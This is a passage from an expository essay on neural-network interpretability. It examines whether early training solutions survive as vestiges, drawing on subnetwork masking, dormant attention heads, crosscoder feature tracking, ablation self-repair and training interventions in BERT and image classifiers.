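This is possible because choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful kind of training. Ten random numbers, some positive and some negative, have 1,024 possible subsets, each with its own sum. For any moderate target, one of these sums will probably be close. Twenty numbers have over a million subsets. A wide random layer offers a similar choice of subsets for every connection the mask needs.

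*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) had already reported the effect in image classifiers, where masks reached good accuracy without changing any weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reported it for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* With pretrained embeddings, their masked random transformers achieved 98 and 92 per cent of the translation scores of trained ones on two datasets. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved that a random attention layer with large enough keys and values very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer with the same input size.

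The existence of a bigram subnetwork in a finished model is therefore almost no evidence of what its layers retain. The subnetwork's compactness is more informative, because Chang and Bergen found that when they limited the number of weights, the correlation was lower in an untrained Pythia 1B than in the trained one. But the untrained model also had random embeddings, so a fairer comparison would limit the mask to 0.17 per cent of the weights in a model with random layers and trained embeddings. If the correlation stayed near 0.96, compactness wouldn't be evidence about the layers either.

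Chang and Bergen acknowledge that continuous sparsification might be too strong a probe and rely on the ablations to argue that their subnetworks aren't arbitrary. They also don't claim that the full model makes bigram predictions internally and then refines them.

### How a masked network differs from the full one

Even in a trained network, a mask can misrepresent how a vestige behaves because it removes everything around the vestige. If later components cancel the old mechanism, the mask can remove those components, and the old behaviour reappears at full strength. A successful search therefore doesn't show whether the full network reuses the vestige or cancels it.

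Normalisation can also amplify a faded vestige. Suppose an old mechanism writes a vector of length 1 into a residual stream of length 100. If the mask removes most of the other contributions and the stream shrinks to length 5, normalisation scales the remainder back up to the usual size. The old mechanism's share of the stream is now 20 times larger, although its weights haven't changed.

Experiments in 2026 on small transformers whose weights were mostly zero exposed further problems. The experiments pruned units rather than single weights, which gives the search less freedom, but the search still found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he".

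Some units also changed function under pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. Another set of circuits, which had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, were found using only sentences in which the two differed in gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits had learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender, a rule the full model can't have been using.

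This last failure is the most worrying one for the study of vestiges. A search that only has to match the network's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs can return a cruder rule than the one the network uses. That rule could be mistaken for a vestige, because an early solution would also be expected to be cruder.

Some extracted circuits are more reliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested 75 circuits from language models that included Pythia 70M. Each circuit outperformed every one of 100 random subgraphs with the same number of connections. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy on the task to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the other six. Circuits pieced together by the search from unrelated parts would be unlikely to pass both tests so consistently. However, the tests measure only whether the task needs those connections, not whether the connections work the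 same way inside the full model.

### Redundant mechanisms that a minimal search misses

Preferring small explanations creates the opposite risk, that the search overlooks a mechanism the network contains. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) raises this problem for parameter decomposition. That method splits each weight matrix into simple parts and trains the split so that as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input.

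One experiment used a toy transformer with a known redundancy, trained to copy a number from one position to the next. During training, each of its two attention layers was randomly disabled 40 per cent of the time, with at least one always left active, so both layers learned to copy. Either layer is enough to produce the right answer, and the decomposition missed many of the parts that did the copying.

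Vigouroux and Sharkey check whether a decomposition has missed any parts by removing the same part from the reduced circuit and, separately, from the full network. If the removal harms only the reduced circuit, the full network probably has a backup that the decomposition left out. The test works only when the backup compensates almost completely, so it applies to few parts. It gave preliminary signs of missing mechanisms in a decomposition of how a small transformer predicts CSS, the code that styles web pages.

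An old mechanism that duplicates a newer one is redundant in this way, so a minimal account of the finished network may well omit it. A completely dormant vestige will never appear in such an account, because the network's outputs are the same without it.

Searching for the old behaviour directly, as Chang and Bergen did, avoids part of this problem. But if a model has two sets of weights that can predict bigrams, an early one and a more compact later one, the size penalty favours the later one, so a mask can find a bigram predictor and still miss the vestige. Chang and Bergen say that the size penalty may leave their subnetworks incomplete.

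### A word-order rule that outlasts its use

Masks over whole attention heads have far less room to invent a mechanism. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, used them on transformers with 48 heads, so each mask consisted of 48 on-or-off choices. (They used randomly sampled gates instead of continuous sparsification, but also froze the weights and penalised the number of heads kept.)

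The transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". The training questions included no such sentences, so both rules fit all of them.

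On a test set where the two rules give different answers, a network that follows the linear rule scores 0 per cent and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the familiar sentence types early, and their scores on this test set rose only later. After 300,000 steps they averaged about 75 per cent over five random seeds. Only some had fully adopted the hierarchical rule.

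Ahuja and colleagues used three objectives to search for subnetworks. The table gives the results at step 15,000, when the full network was still mostly wrong.

| Heads selected to | Accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| (Full network, no selection) | 30% |
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Do well on 100 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule | 100% |
| Do well on the training data and badly on those 100 sentences | 0% |

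The last subnetwork still handled the familiar sentence types perfectly, so it behaved as the linear rule would. The researchers repeated the searches every 1,000 steps. They could find a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5 per cent. They could reliably find both for roughly the last two thirds of training.

A mask can still recover the word-order rule after the network has shifted to the hierarchical rule. All three searches failed on untrained networks, which is a useful control but doesn't establish that the trained network ever used the recovered rule. A mask might have assembled that rule from parts the trained network already contains, such as heads that locate auxiliaries.

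Another experiment better tests whether a mask could build the linear rule from parts of the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on this data must also have been able to locate auxiliaries, yet the search found no linear subnetwork in them, even with 128 different settings. If building the linear rule from those parts were easy, the search should have succeeded here too.

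The same experiment helps to explain why the linear subnetwork lasts. The linear rule answers every training question in the original data correctly, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. The researchers trained with Adam, which in its standard form has no weight decay to remove it either. With the extra examples, the linear rule was wrong on some of the data from the start and apparently never formed. Neither case tests what happens to a linear subnetwork that has formed and then begins to cause errors. Testing that would require training on the original ambiguous data until about step 9,000 and only then adding the extra examples.

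Ahuja and colleagues don't report removing the linear subnetwork's heads from the full network, so its role in the finished network is also unknown. Those heads could be idle, or the hierarchical rule could depend on them. In networks with a single head per layer, the searches on average found neither rule, although the full networks averaged about 70 per cent on the test set. A mask over six heads has only 64 settings, and perhaps none could separate the two rules because the same heads carried out both.

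### The heuristic core

In the language model BERT, early heads seem to support the later solution. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Answering "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words usually works on ordinary examples, but it fails on trick pairs. "The president advised the doctor" has the same words as "The doctor advised the president" but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in training, and accuracy on the trick pairs rose much later.

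Bhaskar and colleagues masked whole heads and MLP layers, partly because masking single weights can produce behaviour quite unlike the original model's. They trained each mask to match the full model's predictions, using 12 random seeds. With half of these components removed, the subnetworks stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on the trick pairs varied widely. With 70 per cent removed, accuracy on ordinary pairs was still around 75 per cent, but the subnetworks failed on nearly all the trick pairs.

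Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it handled trick pairs. The number expected by chance is less than 0.0001. The same nine appeared in the subnetworks from the checkpoint just before the model began to improve on trick pairs. Four of them attend between words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut would require. The researchers call the nine heads the heuristic core.

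Bhaskar and colleagues found that the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network's accuracy grew as the model learned to handle trick pairs. The model seems to have kept its early heads and added others. In the competition between dense and sparse subnetworks that Merrill and co-authors described in grokking, this subnetwork should instead shrink as the sparse one takes over.

The ablations support this. The table shows the model's accuracy on two kinds of trick pair after removing the three most important core heads.

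| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Subject and object swapped | Misleading prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

The later solution clearly depends on these heads, which makes them good candidates for reused vestiges, but it is less clear that they carried out the shortcut. None of the sentences in these trick pairs follows from its partner, so an accuracy of 3.6 per cent means that the model without the three heads labels nearly every pair "follows", as the shortcut would. If these heads had produced that answer, removing them should have made it rarer. Something else in the model still pushes it towards that answer, and the three heads now help to counteract this.

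Another core head may still promote the shortcut. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy from 33.0 to 41.1 per cent on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by 1.8 points. The nine core heads may therefore differ in whether they still promote the shortcut.

The history of these heads is also uncertain. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of those belonged to the original nine. BERT may therefore have had heads for comparing repeated words before it learned either task. Comparing the heads' attention patterns before and after the extra training would settle this, but masking the pretrained model wouldn't, because it can't yet do the tasks.

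The heuristic core and the grammar subnetworks may be more similar than they seem. Ahuja and colleagues found two rules in one network, but two subnetworks can share heads. If the hierarchical rule works by correcting the linear one, its subnetwork would contain the linear rule's heads and a few more, as in BERT. Researchers could test whether the old rule survives beside its replacement or has become part of it by counting the heads the two subnetworks share at the same checkpoint, over several searches.

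## Inactive heads and fading features

Fully trained language models contain many attention heads that contribute almost nothing on most inputs. Some might be leftovers from earlier solutions, but a head can also be inactive because most text lacks the patterns it responds to. A search for the smallest set of weights that reproduces a behaviour would miss any leftovers, so researchers can instead examine what the inactive parts did earlier in training. Studies from 2024 and 2025 counted inactive heads and followed some of them across checkpoints, but none showed that an inactive head had once carried out a solution the network later abandoned.

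### How a head rests

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must always attend to something. When it has nothing useful to add, it usually puts most of its attention on an attention sink, a token that carries little information. The sink is often the first token, which has no earlier text to draw on. The head copies values close to zero from the sink, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

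*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this in a one-layer transformer with a single head. In the artificial data, most tokens followed fixed bigram probabilities, but after any of three trigger tokens, the next token was a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP layer learned the bigrams and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding token on trigger tokens and to the first token on all others. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the bigram predictions.

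If the sink's content is harmless, training moves more attention to it. With more attention on the sink, any remaining content would disturb the predictions more, so training shrinks that content too, which reinforces the shift in attention. Guo and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the sink's attention score grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. The ratio of attention on the sink to attention on other tokens therefore grows roughly as the square root of time. A head that gives the sink 90 per cent of its attention would give it about 99 per cent after 100 times as much training. No sink formed when the researchers used a form of attention whose shares need not add up to one.

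The head in this experiment was inactive on most tokens because it had specialised, and it never lost the function it had learned. Head 16:25 in Llama 2 7B is similarly inactive on Wikipedia articles but active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raises the loss on code but hardly changes it on Wikipedia. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats sinks as gates that switch heads off when they aren't needed, which would make inactivity part of the current mechanism.

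According to Guo and colleagues, a head becomes inactive on a given text when the network can already predict the next token without it and copying from ordinary tokens would make the prediction worse. Both a superseded head and a head that never had a use on that text would meet this condition. Both studies of inactive heads call them "dormant", but a dormant vestige must once have had a function, so "inactive" is the safer word until a head's history is known.

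### How many heads a model can do without

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, defined inactivity by output instead of attention. A head counts as inactive on an input if

(average size of the head's output) / (average for all heads in its layer) < τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. This avoids having to know where the sink is, which varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B mostly rests on the second token, and OLMo-2-7B splits its attention between two sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also found weaker sinks that form in middle layers, in a study of 11 model families.

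The researchers set the outputs of inactive heads to zero, choosing the heads separately for each question, and measured accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The second column of the table gives the largest average share of heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The other columns give the number of heads that were inactive on nearly all or all of the 14,042 exam questions in MMLU, one of the benchmarks.

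| Model | Share silenced per question | Heads inactive on 95% of MMLU | Heads inactive on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6% | 16 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 46 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.3% | 23 | 1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17.5% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2% | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.9% | 36 | 12 |

Many of the heads counted in the large percentages are inactive on some questions and active on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 46 heads (4.5 per cent) were inactive on 95 per cent of questions, and none was inactive on every question. Permanently inactive heads are therefore rare, at least by this definition.

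Even those heads may be active on other kinds of text. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 educational web pages, the model had the fewest inactive heads on code, mathematics, citations and lists, and the most on ordinary prose. The proportion of letters in a text explained 29.5 per cent of the variation by itself. (These results contradict the researchers' suggestion that fluent English might keep more heads active.) Exam questions are therefore a poor test of whether a head has kept an old function, such as completing a common sequence in code.

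The definition can also misclassify heads because it measures a head's output before the head's final matrix, which could enlarge a small output or shrink a large one. The zeroing experiment addresses the case of enlarged outputs, since zeroing important heads would have lowered accuracy. But a cancelled vestige still produces a large output, so this method would count it as active.

Removing the sink token would be a worse test of whether heads are redundant than removing the heads themselves. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting the first token can badly damage a model trained to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend mostly to it are redundant.

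### Heads that fall idle and return

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured inactivity at 109 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Before 5 billion training tokens, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the model's heads were inactive. The share spiked at about 55 billion tokens, then generally declined to 16.5 per cent when training ended at 4 trillion tokens.

Nearly all the heads that ended up inactive must therefore have produced output of ordinary size at first. They could have had a function early in training, since induction heads in Pythia, for comparison, form after about 2 billion tokens. But their early activity isn't evidence that they did anything useful, because an untrained head with random weights also produces output of ordinary size and so counts as active.

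The study also has few checkpoints from the key period. After the first 5 billion tokens, they are about 40 billion tokens apart, so many heads could have learned a function and lost it between two checkpoints. OLMo-2-7B has 928 checkpoints from this stage of training, so researchers could use them to fill in part of the gap.

Some heads change state more than once. Head 15:13 became inactive early and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens, while other heads went from active to inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that this is unexpected if attention sinks reinforce themselves. One possible explanation is that the reinforcement lasts only while the head's output isn't useful, and later changes elsewhere in the network can make it useful. Comparing head 15:13's output before and after its inactive period would show whether it resumed its earlier function or learned a new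 one.

Guo and colleagues had earlier tracked layer 24 of a previous model, OLMo-7B. Attention on the sinks rose quickly to over 90 per cent and stayed there for the rest of training. But they averaged over all the heads in the layer and used a single short prompt, so they could easily have missed an inactive head becoming active.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A network can also stop using a feature, which is a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a property of the text, such as a noun being plural. A network has more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers separate them with a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions of which only a few are active on any token.

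Fitting a separate dictionary to every checkpoint would make it hard to tell which features match. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. If a_θ is the model's activity on a token at checkpoint θ, the crosscoder computes one shared list of feature strengths, f, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activity from it:

f = σ(Σ_θ E_θ·a_θ + b)

â_θ = D_θ·f + b_θ

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_θ and decoder D_θ, and the decoder has one vector per feature. The crosscoder's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with feature strength times the length of the decoder vector. If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, a long decoder vector there only adds error and penalty, so fitting shrinks it. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

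In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the output of a middle layer at 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. The larger dictionary had 98,304 features. To check decoder length as a measure, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from the activity at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length.

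Most features followed one of two patterns:

- *Initialisation features* exist in the random starting network. They drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually decay.
- *Emergent features* mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and reach their peak at various later times.

Ge and colleagues divide training at this turning point into a statistical phase, when the model mainly learns unigram and bigram statistics, and a later feature-learning phase. They suggest that the model compresses the initialisation features to make room for the emergent ones.

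The features that fade are thus mainly ones that training didn't create. That makes them weak candidates for vestiges, though the network may have used some of them during the statistical phase. A random network already gives each token its own vector, and bigram prediction depends on features that identify single tokens. Ablating the initialisation features at step 512 and measuring the damage to bigram predictions would show whether the network was using them.

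#### How long features last

Emergent features last a long time. Most were present, meaning their decoder length exceeded 0.3, at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 would have to be present at 20 or more of them to exceed 60 per cent.

This suggests that few emergent features disappear, but the method may undercount the ones that do. A feature present at only two checkpoints reduces the reconstruction error at only those two, so it is less likely to be included in a dictionary of limited size. Ge and colleagues also designed the crosscoder so that absent features keep a small positive decoder length, so a small length at a late checkpoint does not show that the feature is still present.

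Decoder length also doesn't show whether later layers use a feature. Ge and colleagues estimated this separately for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers". Three features that mark the intervening phrase or its end each had the largest effect at different times during training. The model seems to have replaced parts of its method while still solving the task in a similar way.

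#### Features that lose their effect

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked more directly at when features matter. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much zeroing the feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided the size of this effect by its total across the checkpoints.

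The table gives some of their examples from Pythia 1B. The model's accuracy on the agreement task rose from near chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

| What the feature detects | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word part "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
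| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Familiar word endings seem to matter early in training, and a broader feature for plural nouns becomes important later. By the end, the effect of the "-ans" feature is about 28 per cent of what it was at 1 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that token-specific concepts gradually give way to more general ones. An early agreement rule based on word endings could produce this pattern, but "-ans" still has some effect, so it would be at most a fading vestige.

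The compound-noun feature is a better candidate for a dormant feature, because it had an effect at 4 billion tokens and practically none at 286 billion. A short decoder vector at the last checkpoint would mean that the feature has decayed, and a long one that it is still present but has no effect on this task. In that case, the model could still be using it for something else, because the measurement covers only agreement. One late checkpoint isn't enough to classify a feature, since the effect of the "man" feature nearly vanished and then came back.

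### Useless weights that were never useful

The size of a weight is no better as evidence of idleness. A 2026 note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights, each giving the direct influence of one token, position or feature on another part of the computation. They measured two properties of these weights:

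- *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse.
- *Helpfulness* is how much the average loss rises when the weight is removed. It is negative if the weight does harm.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. For the token "IN", the largest weight of one kind raises the score of "utions" as the next token, which would spell "INutions". That pair never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model counteract it, so it has little effect, and the token's most effective weights are about a thousand times as effective.

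The researchers call this an interference weight. The model has to fit many connections into 256 dimensions, so strengthening one connection also changes others that share its directions. Interference produces conspicuous, useless weights that look like vestiges but are not left over from an earlier solution. The "utions" weight could never have been useful for predicting what follows "IN", so it is closer to a spandrel than to a vestige.

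Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01. Each virtual weight comes from a product of matrices, and each parameter contributes to many virtual weights, so a small matrix entry can still matter through some of those products. The result therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the network's parameters are idle.

Contributions can also cancel when neither is known to be left over from an earlier mechanism. One feature in the model responds to line breaks and receives information about position by two routes. Their contributions vary in opposite directions, and the sum stays nearly constant. Someone who found only one of the routes might mistake it for a cancelled remnant.

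### What would connect an idle part to its past

None of these studies showed that an idle head or feature had contributed to a superseded solution at an early checkpoint, which is the evidence needed to link the two. Guo and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured idleness but did not ablate the idle heads at early checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues came closer by estimating each feature's effect at several stages, but a weaker effect on one task doesn't establish that the model has abandoned a solution.

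OLMo-2-7B would be an easy model to start with because both kinds of head have already been studied in it. Feucht and colleagues scored its heads for copying single tokens throughout training, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified inactive heads in the same model. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether any head that once copied tokens is now inactive. Ablating that head at a checkpoint where it still copied tokens would test whether the model had relied on it.

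A further experiment could test whether the idle head retains its old mechanism. If the head gives 98 per cent of its attention to a sink and 1.5 per cent to the token it used to copy, blocking the sink would rescale the remaining shares to add up to one and give the old target 75 per cent. If the head then raises the same logits as it did at the early checkpoint, the old mechanism has survived. If it attends elsewhere or writes something unrelated, training has probably erased or overwritten that mechanism.

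## Experiments that stop the early structure from forming

Ablation can mislead in either direction about whether a finished network still needs an early component. Researchers can instead change training so that the component never forms, or forms only temporarily, and then compare the final networks. They have done this with neurons that respond to one class of image and with attention heads that follow grammar. Image classifiers do well without most of the selective neurons unless the suppression is both very strong and present from the first training step. A language model that never forms the grammatical attention ends up with a higher loss and probably worse grammar. That experiment didn't test whether the model still needs this attention after its grammar has developed.

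### How late ablation misleads

A useful component can look idle because later components compensate for its loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of what the top token's logit would otherwise have lost. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less.

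When a component is ablated, only the extra contribution from the attention layer hides the component's usefulness. The MLP layers counteract the component's output and subtract less once that output is gone, so ablation correctly measures what the component and the MLP layers contribute together.

Repair is much less regular for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined it as

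self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On ordinary text, the amount varied too widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head, for a single percentage to describe it well. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing a head that had been promoting the correct token made that token more likely.

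Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from other components. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the right token's logit is 15 and the stream shrinks by 2 per cent, the rescaling adds about 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. Setting a head's output to zero distorts the scale more than replacing it with its average or with its output on other text.

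*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair in general occurs because ablation releases an existing opposition between components, not because the network reacts to damage. Much of what looks like backup would then be cancellation. The evidence comes from a single task with a True or False answer.

Self-repair is a particular problem for comparisons between checkpoints, because it can change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked head 9:9, which takes part in the name task, while a model was being fine-tuned. Self-repair for this head grew steadily during much of the fine-tuning, possibly because more backup heads developed. If ablating a head does less damage at each checkpoint, the head might therefore be doing the same work as before, while the rest of the model compensates more for its loss.

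Researchers can expose a backup by freezing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a head u compensates for the loss of a set of heads S as

repair = performance with S ablated − performance with S ablated and u frozen

A head whose output is frozen can't compensate when another head is ablated. If ablating an apparently idle head becomes harmful once the outputs of its possible backups are frozen, that head wasn't idle.

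The opposite error is to conclude that a network uses a component because removing it does damage, as could happen with Saphra's hypothetical grammatical heads.

A score can also move for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Catherine Olsson and co-authors found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that ablating most heads individually raised the in-context learning score they used. This score measures how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Suppose the loss is 3.5 at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, and ablating a head raises these to 3.9 and 3.3. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions.

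### Neurons that respond to one class

Early work on training interventions studied class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks have to learn such neurons. Ablation can't answer this, because it removes neurons from a network that has already trained with them.

They scored each neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

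where m is its average activity on its favourite class and r its average on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. They then added the network's average selectivity, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. Training could now lower the loss by making neurons less selective.

In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, penalising selectivity at strength 1 reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At strength 3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy dropped below the unpenalised level only when selectivity was below about 0.10. ResNet-20, a smaller network trained on easier images, lost only about 2 per cent accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity instead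 of penalising it reduced accuracy in every network tested.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons, which a score for each individual neuron would miss. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore prevented much of the structure from forming, rather than only spreading it across neurons.

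#### Suppression at different times

Networks seem to learn more class selectivity than they need. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) suspected that this selectivity matters only at the start of training. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, though not to zero. They call what remains a vestige.

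The ablations support this only in part. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers generally did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, but removing random neurons did even more damage at every epoch. If the selective neurons had carried out an early solution, we would expect removing them to do more damage than removing random ones.

A penalty on selectivity of strength 20, applied to the early and middle layers from the start, lowered accuracy throughout training. When the penalty started at epoch 1 or epoch 5 instead, the network did almost as well as one without it. The network seems to benefit from selective neurons during its first pass through the data and to manage well without them afterwards.

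But missing that first phase does no permanent harm. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty from the start and lifted it after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. The damage lasted only when the penalty began early and was never lifted. A penalty of strength 1 made little difference no matter when it started.

The harm at strength 20 may also have little to do with selectivity. A very strong penalty of any kind could make it hard for a network to learn from random weights, but might do little harm to one that already has useful features. An equally strong penalty on some unrelated property, applied from the start in one run and from epoch 1 in another, would test this. The published curves are also averages over many neurons, so they don't show whether the selective neurons at epoch 90 are the same ones as at epoch 1.

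### Attention that follows grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, applied the approach to BERT, which learns by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head might connect "builds" with its subject "bird", and another with its object "nests". The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they chose the best head for each type of relation and counted how often a word's strongest attention link, in either direction, was with the word it grammatically depends on.

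Evidence from finished models conflicted. Earlier work had found that removing syntactic heads did more damage than removing other heads. But in 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of syntactic attention and either the loss or grammatical ability. This result would be expected if syntactic attention were a vestige, because its strength in the finished model would no longer matter. However, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests instead that the models simply differed too little in syntactic attention for any effect to show.

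Syntactic attention spiked near step 20,000, as the loss dropped steeply. As soon as syntactic attention levelled off, scores on a grammar test called BLiMP began to rise quickly. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and the model passes if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

#### Suppressing and promoting it

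One change coming before another doesn't show that it causes the other, so Chen and colleagues manipulated syntactic attention directly. They trained BERT with the loss

L = L_fill + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

where L_fill is the ordinary loss for filling in words. The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing on the grammar test would score 50 per cent.

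| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Permanent suppression prevented both the spike in syntactic attention and the sudden improvement in grammar. The model's loss never caught up with the ordinary model's. Its grammar score at step 300,000 was 13 points lower, but both averages have a standard error of 5 points, so the true gap could be much smaller. Promotion made both the spike and the improvement in grammar come earlier. These joint changes are better evidence of a causal link than the order of the two events in a single run.

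Promoting syntactic attention throughout training, however, gave the highest loss of all, with little or no gain in grammar. When fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the permanently suppressed model scored 0.69 at step 100,000 and 0.73 at step 300,000, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary model. With enough training, it evidently learned other ways to do most of what those tasks require.

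#### Early need and later need

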